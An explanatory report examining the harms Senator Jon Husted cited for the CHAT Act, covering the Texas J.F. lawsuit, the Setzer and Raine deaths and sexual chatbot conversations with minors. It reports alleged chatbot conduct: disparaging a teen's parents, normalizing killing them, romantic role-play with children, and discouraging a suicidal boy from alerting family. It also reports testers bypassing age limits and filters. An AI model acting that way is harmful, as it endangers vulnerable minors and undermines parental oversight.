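# The Harms Jon Husted Cited in Support of the CHAT Act

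## What Husted said, and the Texas lawsuit he cited

The Children Harmed by AI Technology Act, or CHAT Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that would restrict how people under 18 use companion chatbots, which are AI programs whose main purpose is to simulate friendship, emotional closeness or therapeutic talk. The most frequently mentioned example is Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters, many of them made by other users. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill on 4 September 2025. On 28 July 2026 he introduced a revised version, the CHAT Act 2.0, with Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat.

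People who want rules for these products cite chatbots that encourage violence or self-harm, teenagers who died by suicide after growing attached to a chatbot, and sexual conversations between chatbots and minors. Husted's own published case consists of only two general claims and one example, a lawsuit from Texas.

### Husted and his statements

Governor Mike DeWine appointed Husted in January 2025 to the Senate seat JD Vance left to become vice president. Husted lost the seat to Democrat Sherrod Brown on 3 November 2026, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*. In office, he promoted both AI and limits on it. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, *Freshman wishlist*, he called AI "the most powerful assistive technology in my lifetime" and urged Congress to embrace it.

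Husted is still in the Senate. Ohio law ends his term on 15 December 2026, and a spokesman for Ohio's secretary of state told the Marietta Times that Husted will serve all of it (*Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026). In *Answering your questions* (2026), Brown expected to take the seat in mid-December at the earliest, or on 3 January if the Senate adjourns before the 15th.

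Sen. Jon Husted made his case for the first bill in *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content*, a press release of 8 September 2025. He argued that adults and companies have a duty to protect children "when chatbots expose minors to explicit content or encourage harmful behavior." The evidence is in a background note at the foot of the page. His office wrote there that chatbots have prompted users to harm themselves and have exposed minors to adult content, but gave no case, study or date for these claims. It then cited "one Texas case", in which it said a chatbot on Character.AI "encouraged a teenager to kill his parents because they restricted his screen time."

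Ten months later, Sen. Jon Husted's office repeated both sentences word for word when it announced the new bill in *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026). The next day, Sen. Andy Kim's office moved the Texas sentence up into the body of its own release, *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026). By then the company and the family had announced a settlement. Neither office mentioned the settlement or told readers that the sentence repeats an allegation.

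Husted's remarks to local broadcasters add little evidence. He told the Lima station WLIO, for *Sen. Husted proposes safeguards for kids using AI Companion Chatbots* (2025), that AI is "an incredible productivity tool" that can also take teenagers, "perhaps, into a dark place" that harms their mental health. In arguing for a federal law, he told WHIO-TV in Dayton that it would also reach foreign actors. He may not have been referring to the CHAT Act. The station's report places the bill before the Senate Judiciary Committee, but both CHAT bills went to the Commerce Committee, and Husted has another chatbot bill, the SIMS Act. That bill would punish people who create chatbots that imitate children in sexually explicit conversations, according to his office's newsletter *Protecting kids online* (2026).

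In the WHIO report, it was Tony Coder, head of the Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation, not Husted, who pointed to children around the country who died by suicide after forming relationships with chatbots. In the two press releases, the newsletter and the two broadcast interviews, Husted does not name Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, the two teenagers whose deaths figure most in this debate, or cite the Senate hearing at which their parents testified.

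His statements matter more than a sponsor's usually would because neither bill has a findings section, where Congress sets out the facts it is acting on. Another chatbot bill before Congress, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, or GUARD Act, has one, and its list of risks to children includes grooming, addiction, self-harm and harm to others. Anyone who wants to know which harms the CHAT Act is meant to address has to rely on the press releases and the Texas lawsuit Husted cited.

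### What the two bills would require

The first bill, the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), works mainly by controlling access to companion chatbots. Every user would need an account, and the company would have to verify each user's age with a commercially available method. It would also have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. If a user was a minor, the company would have to link the account to a parent's verified account and get that parent's consent before the minor could chat.

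Once a minor had access, the company would have three further duties. It would have to tell the parent immediately about any "suicidal ideation", which the bill defines as dialogue in which the minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide. It would have to block the minor from any companion chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication. It would also have to show a pop-up at the start of a conversation, and at least every 60 minutes after that, stating that the user is not talking to a human. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce these rules. The Consumer Choice Center objected in *The CHAT Act* that the bill, though well meant, risks "a privacy and compliance nightmare."

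The *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* shifts the focus from who can use a chatbot to what the chatbot does. It sorts chatbots into three tiers: educational, companion, and those used for mental health support. Operators in every tier would have to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging or normalizing self-harm, suicide or physical violence. The same duty covers sexually explicit communication with minors, posing as a human or a licensed clinician, simulating a romance with a minor, and fostering a minor's emotional dependency.

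For the companion tier, the bill adds an hourly reminder that the chatbot is not human and a prompt every 90 minutes to take a break. It also bans keeping any memory of earlier conversations with a minor, except what compliance requires. The chatbot would have to refer a minor in crisis to the 988 lifeline and other services, and could not offer crisis counseling itself. Minors could use the mental health tier only under a licensed professional's supervision. Husted's office said it had also responded to industry complaints by exempting customer service and video game chatbots, which the text does within limits.

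Husted's office listed "pre-deployment risk assessments" in its release among the safeguards for riskier systems, but the bill's text does not require them. Operators of mental health chatbots would instead need a risk management program, under which staff would monitor the chatbots, learn crisis de-escalation and keep records, all of which can happen after the chatbots are deployed. The bill would also direct a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to study how companion and mental health chatbots affect self-harm, suicide, emotional dependency and the exploitation of minors. Setting rules while the harms are still being studied is defensible when children may be at risk, though in calling for the study the sponsors concede that the size of those harms is still an open question.

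Neither bill has got far. An undated tracker page, Policy Soup's *S. 2714 (119th) Bill Overview*, shows no action on the first bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee, and another tracker, PRIA, lists one cosponsor, Husted's Ohio colleague Bernie Moreno. The U.S. Congress' entry for the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026) lists the second bill as S. 5154 and shows that it was referred to the same committee. On 5 August 2026, a week after Husted and Kim announced their bill, that committee advanced two other chatbot bills, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, or CCDH (2026), which campaigns for such laws. One of them, the CHATBOT Act, would require parental consent for teenagers, much as Husted's first bill would. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, after which Kim, but not Husted, could reintroduce the CHAT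 Act.

### The case of J.F.

Two mothers filed the Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in the Eastern District of Texas on 9 December 2024. One sued on behalf of a boy identified in court papers as J.F., the other on behalf of a younger girl. The defendants are the company behind Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Nearly everything the public knows about J.F. comes from the mothers' *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), which, like any complaint, states one side's allegations before a court has tested them.

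J.F. was 17 when his mother, A.F., sued. She described him as a kind and affectionate boy with high-functioning autism who adored his little brother. He had begun to struggle at school just before the pandemic, so his parents taught him at home, where he thrived. They allowed no social media, limited his screen time, and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. J.F. downloaded Character.AI without his parents' knowledge in about April 2023, when he was 15. The controls did not block it because it was rated 12+ in Apple's store until July 2024.

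Soon afterwards, by his mother's account, he almost stopped talking. He hid in his room, lost twenty pounds in a few months, and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He raged at his parents, especially over screen time, and accused them of ruining his life. A psychologist and other therapists could not explain the change. When A.F. took his phone in September 2023 to look for a cause, he pushed her. She took it again in late October, and he punched, kicked and bit her. His parents began to discuss whether he needed to live in an institution.

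A.F. found the app in early November, while J.F. slept. She was reading his texts and saw one urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI. He had attached a screenshot of a chat that was hostile to his parents.

In the chats she then read, as her lawyers presented them, J.F. complained about his parents, and the characters agreed with him and went further, treating his limit of two hours of free time a day as abuse. One character brought up self-harm and said it had done this itself. J.F. later hurt himself, which his mother said he had never done before. When he wrote that he planned to show his parents his injuries so they could help, a character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care." Another character instead asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline. A character modeled on the singer Billie Eilish taunted him for putting up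 with his parents and kept telling him to "just do something about it."

The complaint includes a screenshot of the message Husted's sentence refers to. NPR quoted the message in a report that MPR News ran as *Lawsuit* in December 2024. J.F. had been complaining about his screen time. The message began, "You know sometimes I'm not surprised when I read the news," and gave the example "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse." It continued, "I just have no hope for your parents," followed by a frowning face.

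Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit with NPR. A spokesperson said the company limited what its chatbots could say to teenagers, including through a separate model for teenage users that made "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely. Google stressed that it and Character.AI were separate companies.

The two sides also fought over arbitration, a private alternative to court that companies commonly write into the terms users accept when they sign up. A.F.'s lawyers had already pleaded that she never entered into any agreement with the company, that any agreement with her son was void, and that she disowned any such agreement on his behalf while he was still a minor. A settlement was announced in January 2026. No judge or jury has ruled on whether the allegations about what the chatbot did to J.F. are true, and because of the settlement, none is likely to in this case.

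### "Encouraged"

In the words that NPR quoted, the chatbot did not urge J.F. to kill his parents or tell him to do anything else. It wrote that it was not surprised that some children kill parents who have abused them, and it grouped his own parents, who had limited his phone use, with those abusive parents. This was still an alarming thing to send to an angry boy of 15 or 16.

A.F.'s lawyers described what the chatbot did in different terms. The heading of the relevant part of the complaint reads "C.AI Encouraged J.F. To Murder His Parents", but the text beneath it says the chatbot "suggested" that killing them was a reasonable response to the limits. Elsewhere the lawyers wrote only that it "might be" reasonable. The NPR report uses "hinted" in its headline and "sympathized" in its text. Husted's office used the verb from the complaint's heading, the strongest of these, and left out the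 word "alleged".

However, J.F. read the message as part of a longer run of conversations. If the screenshots are representative, he had been hearing for months that his parents were cruel and did not love him, and at least one character was goading him to act. A person who talked to a teenager that way could fairly be accused of egging him on, even without proposing a killing. But that argument depends on all of the conversations, and only a fraction of them is public. A.F. captured what she could from the phone, and the company held the rest.

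The claim that the messages exist is fairly well supported. The lawyers stated that they had not edited the screenshots, and Character.AI labels any reply that a user has altered. It is much less certain that the messages caused J.F.'s collapse. His mother's evidence is mostly that he was well before he downloaded the app and deteriorated afterward. That timing cannot rule out that something else was going wrong in 2023 and that J.F. went to the chatbots because of it. A trial might have brought out the full chat logs and his medical history. Husted could safely have written that, according to a lawsuit since settled, a chatbot told a teenager who was complaining about screen time that it was not surprised when children kill abusive parents.

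### Whether the bills fit the case

J.F. was able to use Character.AI because its app store rating got it past his parents' controls. If the CHAT Act had been in force in April 2023, the rating would not have mattered. The company would have had to check his age and obtain a parent's consent before his first conversation, and parents who had ruled out TikTok and Snapchat would very probably have refused. The bill shields a company that relied in good faith on the age information a user provided, so long as it also followed federal guidance and accepted industry standards, and a determined teenager might have got through. Still, the age check and consent requirement is the provision that bears most directly on what happened to J.F.

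The alerts might also have helped, under either bill. J.F. wrote to the characters about hurting himself, so the company would have had to notify his parents, who spent those months looking for an explanation. But the duty would arise only from J.F.'s own messages. If a character raised the subject first, as his mother alleged one did, the company would not have to alert his parents until he wrote about hurting himself.

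The first bill has no rule on violence, the subject of Husted's only example. A company could send J.F. the message about children who kill their parents and still comply with the CHAT Act, as long as it verified his age, obtained his mother's consent, and showed him a pop-up every hour.

Section 3 of Version 2.0 closes that gap by creating a duty to prevent a chatbot from "encouraging or normalizing" physical violence. The message to J.F. fits "normalizing" much better than "encouraging", so a regulator would not need to show that Husted chose the right word. But because the duty is only to take reasonable measures, one bad message would not by itself prove a violation.

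The first version of the bill required verified ages and verified consent. Under the new version, 2.0, a new user only has to state an age and a date of birth. If the answer indicates a minor, someone must supply a parent's contact details, and the minor can do this himself. J.F. could have entered an earlier birth year or given an email address of his own. So although 2.0 deals with the message Husted cited, it would have done less than the first version to keep J.F. away from it.

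The 2.0 bill would have covered more of what J.F.'s mother described, if it had applied to him at all. Most of her account concerns attachment. Characters professed love for J.F., and he vowed to get back to them at the first chance. The 2.0 rules against emotional dependency, simulated romance and lasting memory address this, and the first bill has nothing like them. J.F. also talked to a character that presented itself as a psychologist, which might have put the app in the mental health tier, where he could not have used it without a professional's supervision. Neither bill has a rule against a chatbot disparaging a child's parents, which is what most of the screenshots show.

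## The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and the parents' Senate testimony

Husted did not mention the two deaths that come up most often in arguments for chatbot rules. Sewell Setzer III of Florida was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. Adam Raine of California was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Their parents sued the companies and then testified in the Senate, where senators used the testimony to argue for their own bills. Sponsors of chatbot legislation in Ohio have also cited such deaths. Tony Coder, the suicide-prevention advocate who backed safeguards alongside Husted, spoke of such deaths only in general terms.

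### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, is a lawyer. In October 2024 she sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. In her written *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) she called herself the first person in the country to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide. According to her complaint, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and grew attached to a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

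Garcia told the Senate that chatbots on the app posed as Sewell's romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help. On his last night, he asked what it would say if he could come home to it right now. It replied, "Please do, my sweet king," and he died minutes later.

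Taken alone, that reply is romantic and does not mention death. It is much worse if "come home" already meant dying in their conversations, or if Sewell's other messages that night made his intention clear. Garcia's lawyers have read more messages from those minutes, but Garcia said she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed them as trade secrets. In the company's favor, an earlier chat that the New York Times published in October 2024 shows the character telling Sewell not to talk about hurting himself and saying it would not let him.

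Garcia argued that Character.AI was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is responsible for the injuries it causes, even if nobody can show that the company was careless. The defects she described were in the product's design rather than in any one message. They included humanlike mannerisms, constant validation, a memory that built up a profile of the child, and the lack of any system for alerting an adult.

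Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write because users have a right to receive it. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She accepted that the company could raise its users' free-speech rights, but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

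The ruling was a setback for the company, but a narrow one. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and she left room for the company to raise free speech again. The company never had to, because Garcia settled with it, its founders and Google in January 2026, in the same round of settlements that ended J.F.'s case. The parties did not publish the terms. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, so the free-speech question is still open for the next lawsuit and for any law that restricts what a chatbot may write to a minor.

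### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, nine days before Husted introduced the CHAT Act. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, in part as a study aid, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Within a few months it was his closest companion. When he talked about his brother, ChatGPT wrote that the brother had "only met the version of you, you let him see," but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. His parents thought he used it for studying until after his death, when they searched his phone for signs of bullying or an online dare and found the chats. Matthew Raine later told senators that the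 "homework helper" had become a confidant and then "a suicide coach."

The Raines also argued that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations. They said the company already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in the same way for self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post on how it handled users in distress, acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission supports part of the Raines' case, since Adam's conversations went on for months, but it does not show that the safeguards failed in his conversations.

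OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It wrote that his full chat history showed he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards.

Both sides agree that ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to a suicide hotline. At the Senate hearing, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, noted that Matthew Raine's written testimony described these referrals. ChatGPT also continued to discuss suicide with Adam. OpenAI should have planned for a teenager in crisis trying to get past its safeguards, which weakens its point about evasion. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get past them.

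The case has not been resolved. On 3 February 2026, a Superior Court of California judge grouped it with 11 other ChatGPT lawsuits so that one court could handle them together (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the Raines, describes the shared issue in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o, the model Adam used, is a defective product.

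By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

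Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of calling its products safe when they were not, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their examples include failing to discourage suicide. The suits show how widely officials now share the concern, but they add only allegations.

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

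Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing as head of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. Hawley invited executives from Meta and other companies, but they declined.

Five witnesses testified under oath. Garcia, Matthew Raine and J.F.'s mother, who appeared as "Jane Doe," spoke about their sons. The other two were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advocates for children's safety online, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Torney and Klobuchar brought up that day's news about Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in 2023 and whose parents learned only in 2025 that she had talked to a Character.AI chatbot.

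Garcia told the senators that Sewell's death was avoidable and that chatbots in their current form are not safe for children. She asked for age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off them. In writing, she also requested safety testing, crisis protocols, a ban on "romantic or sensual" output to children, protection for product liability suits, and parental access to children's data. She wanted Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI. Even if Congress wrote that into law, the courts would still decide what the amendment protects.

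Raine demanded only that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked what would help most, he called parental controls the bare minimum, because he would not want a 20-year-old to have conversations like Adam's either. He told Klobuchar that a chatbot should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor at all.

The CHAT bills would have met these requests only in part. The first bill has the age checks Garcia wanted but would admit minors whose parents consent. Version 2.0 adds the ban on simulated romance and the crisis protocols she asked for. It also comes close to what Raine asked for, because it requires companies to prevent their chatbots from encouraging suicide among adults as well as minors. Neither bill requires safety testing before release or gives families a right to sue. Hawley considered lawsuits the most important remedy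 and said companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury."

One provision of 2.0 would require companies to give minors a simple way to delete their conversation history. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it might work against parents in Garcia's position, because both families learned what had happened largely from conversations their sons had not deleted.

Husted does not speak in the transcript, and no senator who speaks mentions his bill. He introduced it 12 days before the hearing, so the testimony could not have prompted the bill, though it could support it. Both lawsuits were already public when he introduced the bill and could have prompted it, but he has not said that they did.

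Other bills followed more directly from the testimony. Hawley and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court over harms their systems cause. In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which in its original form would bar minors from AI companions altogether. OpenAI launched parental controls later in September, and Character.AI announced in October that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18.

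### Whether the chatbots caused the deaths

Garcia and Raine told the senators that chatbots had caused their sons' deaths. In each case, the argument depends on three premises: the boy was at risk, the chatbot responded harmfully, and he would have lived if it had responded differently. Chat logs are good evidence for only some of these premises.

By their parents' accounts, both boys told a chatbot that they were thinking about suicide. Chat logs can show that a boy was in danger when he wrote, but it is much harder to learn from them when the danger began or why. OpenAI traces Adam's suicidal thoughts to years before he used ChatGPT. His father had no idea Adam was struggling and believes ChatGPT changed his thinking within months. Both accounts could be accurate, because teenagers hide such thoughts. If OpenAI is right, ChatGPT's replies mattered more, because a bad reply can do the most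 harm to someone already at risk.

Garcia makes the larger claim that the chatbots put Sewell at risk in the first place. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, she told the hearing that he shut himself in his room, gave up hiking and fishing, lost interest in his little brothers and did worse at school. As with J.F., the timing fits his mother's account, but it would also fit a depression that began for another reason and led him to use the app.

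The logs are most useful for judging how the chatbot responded, and on that question the Raines have the stronger evidence. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it presumably includes every hotline referral and ChatGPT tends to write more than its users. One exchange is far more damaging. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone in his family would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, writing, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the log is accurate, that reply to a suicidal 16-year-old was unacceptable in any context.

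Asked about this exchange, Raine said, "Had it answered differently, I believe Adam would be here today." His belief is reasonable, though the chat logs can't confirm it. Adam had described a way for his family to find out, and ChatGPT discouraged it. People who get help through a suicidal crisis usually do not go on to die by suicide. Still, Adam's survival would have depended on his going through with the idea, his family noticing in time, and their help being enough. The public evidence points to no comparable moment for Sewell. A crisis message in place of "Please do" might have interrupted him, but nobody can know whether it would have.

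A jury in a civil case decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and it can hold a company liable even if the company's product was only one of several causes. Congress needs even less proof to pass a safety rule. A chatbot talking a suicidal child out of alerting his parents is a good reason for one, even if no one can prove that the reply caused his death.

### Whether the bills reach ChatGPT

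Character.AI falls under both bills. According to the U.S. Congress's text, the first bill covers programs whose "primary purpose" is to simulate personal or emotional contact with the user. Character.AI's users talk to simulated people, so it meets this test even though the company could describe the service as entertainment.

It is less clear whether the first bill covers ChatGPT. OpenAI built it for many tasks, and people use it to write, study and program. The Raines thought of it as a study tool. If "primary purpose" means the purpose of the program as a whole, the bill does not cover ChatGPT, even if some of its conversations become emotional.

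The argument for covering ChatGPT under the CHAT Act starts with its design. In a filing attached to the Superior Court of California's order, lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs now grouped with the Raines argued that ChatGPT's persistent memory, humanlike manner and constant agreement foster psychological dependency. A regulator who accepted this might conclude that simulating a relationship is central to the product. But it could be central without being the primary purpose, because a product designed to keep people attached can still exist mainly for something else.

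The CHAT Act 2.0 does not settle whether ChatGPT would be covered. It excludes chatbots programmed for "a highly specialized and narrow task," and gives productivity and research chatbots as examples. OpenAI could point to those examples, but ChatGPT is neither specialized nor narrow, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Even so, the bill would cover ChatGPT only if it met the definition, which keeps the "primary purpose" test and adds chatbots that exist for "primarily educational purposes."

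The definitions of the tiers are looser, covering chatbots "marketed, or reasonably used" for companionship or mental health support. Each tier describes a kind of companion chatbot, so ChatGPT would first have to qualify as one. If it did, a broad reading could place it in the mental health tier, which minors could use only under a professional's supervision, because many people use it for emotional support. But Congress would presumably say so more plainly if it meant to take the most popular chatbot away from most teenagers.

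The narrower reading is therefore more natural for both bills, though a court could disagree. The Federal Trade Commission could write rules under 2.0, but only Congress could change the definition. As introduced, the GUARD Act's test is whether a chatbot is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated companionship, even if that isn't its main purpose. That wording would fit ChatGPT much better.

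This gap matters most for the alert to parents that both CHAT bills require. Adam's case is probably the best argument for that alert, because he received many hotline referrals, which the first bill also requires, while his parents, who could have stepped in, knew nothing. Yet on the natural reading of either bill, OpenAI would not have had to alert them.

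## Sexual conversations between chatbots and minors

Husted also claimed, in general terms, that chatbots have exposed minors to adult content, which can mean very different things. It most obviously covers sexually explicit text, such as a chatbot describing sex acts to a child or acting them out in a shared story. It might also cover romantic or sensual role-play, with flirting, kissing and declarations of love but nothing explicit. Some supporters of new rules also worry about adults having sexual conversations with chatbots that pose as children.

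Chatbots that pose as children do not really fit Husted's claim, because an adult can use one when no minor is involved. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) found Character.AI characters with the names, pictures and voices of children, but did not test whether they would have sexual conversations. Husted's SIMS Act, which he introduced with three other senators on 10 June 2026, would impose criminal and civil penalties on the owners and operators of such chatbots. It would not stop a chatbot that plays an adult from having a sexual conversation with a real child, although a co-sponsor, Chris Coons of Delaware, suggested otherwise in the press release, *Husted introduces bill to protect kids from sexually explicit AI chatbots* (2026).

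### Two lawsuits over 11-year-olds

The Texas lawsuit that Husted cited also involves a second child, whom his office did not mention. The complaint in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) calls her B.R. She was nine when a sixth grader showed her Character.AI at a youth group her mother organized. B.R. downloaded the app, "presumably registering as a user older than she was," and used it for almost two years. Her mother, A.R., found out in October 2024, when B.R. was 11. A.R. alleges that the app consistently exposed her daughter to "hypersexualized interactions" and led her to develop sexualized behavior too early.

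These allegations are much less detailed than J.F.'s. They fill eight short paragraphs, which quote none of B.R.'s chats, and "hypersexualized" could mean anything from flirting to explicit description. The lawyers also alleged that both children made it clear they were minors, including by telling the chatbots. If B.R. did that, the company had a sign of her real age, whatever she entered when she registered. But JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported a settlement, so nobody will test the claim at trial.

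On 19 December 2025, a Virginia Beach nurse identified in court papers as D.W. filed a lawsuit in Virginia against Character.AI, its founders and Google on behalf of her 11-year-old son, A.W. According to The Independent's *Mom sues Character.AI after 11-year-old son found sexting with 'Whitney Houston'*, she alleges that characters imitating Whitney Houston and Marilyn Monroe drew him into graphic sexual role-play in December 2024. He typed only a few words at a time, and her lawyers argue that he did not understand enough to take part.

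The complaint includes a screenshot in which Character.AI's filter stopped a message partway through. D.W.'s lawyers say the filter did not end the conversation, so the chatbot kept generating similar messages until some got past it. If the screenshot is genuine, it is good evidence that the app sent explicit text to the boy's account.

The evidence that the chats harmed A.W. is weaker. D.W. believes they lasted a week or two at most. She says A.W. has since become angry and withdrawn, and he now sees a therapist. Explicit messages could well upset a child of 11, but D.W. also took away his phone, which could account for some of the anger. Law360's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025) lists the claims as negligence and strict liability, and they remain allegations. Character.AI would not discuss them, but pointed out that its terms require users to be at least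 13.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots have sexual conversations with children and expose them to "unwanted sexual remarks or advances" (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). Common Sense Media had used the same phrase nine months earlier to describe what it tested for on Character.AI. The state may be relying partly on that test, in which case its complaint is not separate evidence.

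### Meta's internal rules

The best-documented example involves Meta. On 14 August 2025, three weeks before Husted introduced the CHAT Act, Reuters published a report by Jeff Horwitz on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document, which was more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It applied to Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, and to the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

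The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. One example was addressed to an eight-year-old. The rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but the passages Horwitz quoted contain no matching limit for teenagers.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After questions from Reuters, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta already prohibited content that sexualizes children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

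Stone's explanation is possible, since a mistake can survive in a document of that length. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The document cannot show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children. It set out what they were permitted to do, which it described as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable."

The day after the report, Hawley (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and opened a Senate investigation into whether Meta's products enabled the exploitation of children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He demanded every version of the rules, the company's incident reports, and documents showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why. Four days later, a letter published by Sen. Brian Schatz's office (2025) said it was still unclear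 what Meta had revised. Meta had declined to give Reuters the new text.

After the September hearing, Sen. Josh Hawley also sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). His letters show what he suspected and wanted to find out, but they add no evidence about sexual conversations.

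Husted could have cited the Meta document in his press release of 8 September. It would have been better evidence than an unsupported sentence about adult content, but it would also have exposed a weakness in his bill, which does not restrict conversations that are romantic but not sexual.

### Tests by adults posing as minors

Two advocacy groups tested chatbots by having adults pose as teenagers. One of them, Common Sense Media, worked with a Stanford psychiatry lab to test Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It reported in *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) that testers could easily get sexual exchanges from these products and bypass their age limits.

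The results for Character.AI were more mixed. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that the app refused many sexual prompts from teen test accounts, but testers still obtained sexual replies. For some testers, the restrictions seemed to disappear when they switched from typing to voice. In one voice conversation, a character was willing to continue sexually even after the tester, posing as a 14-year-old, stated that age.

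ParentsTogether Action, working with the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, published a more detailed count in September 2025. Its researchers created personas of five children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten Character.AI characters for each, all with at least 5,000 interactions. They told each character the child's age within the first five minutes. After a 15-minute conversation, they dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies and talked longer with the other 26.

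In about 50 hours, they recorded 669 harmful interactions, 296 of them involving grooming and sexual exploitation. All 296 came from characters playing adults. These interactions ranged from flirting and kissing to simulated sex acts, and some characters told a child to hide a relationship from parents.

The researchers arrived at the headline figure of one harmful interaction every five minutes by counting each harmful reply separately, so one long scene could add many to the total. They also brought up sensitive subjects themselves in some conversations. In one published example, a chatbot playing a 34-year-old teacher hinted at romantic feelings, and the tester, posing as a 12-year-old, said she felt the same. A real child might have replied as the tester did or left the conversation.

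The examples do support one of D.W.'s allegations. In several, Character.AI's filter blocked a message in which the character tried to begin a sexual encounter, but the scene continued, which is close to what her lawyers described. ParentsTogether Action published its results three months before she sued.

Common Sense Media can rate a product "Unacceptable" for a severe harm even if that harm is infrequent, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. This is a sensible way to judge a product for children, but the rating does not estimate how many children are harmed. The group's testing institute gets some of its funding from makers of products it rates, while the group itself campaigns for restrictions on those products. The institute says it has full editorial independence.

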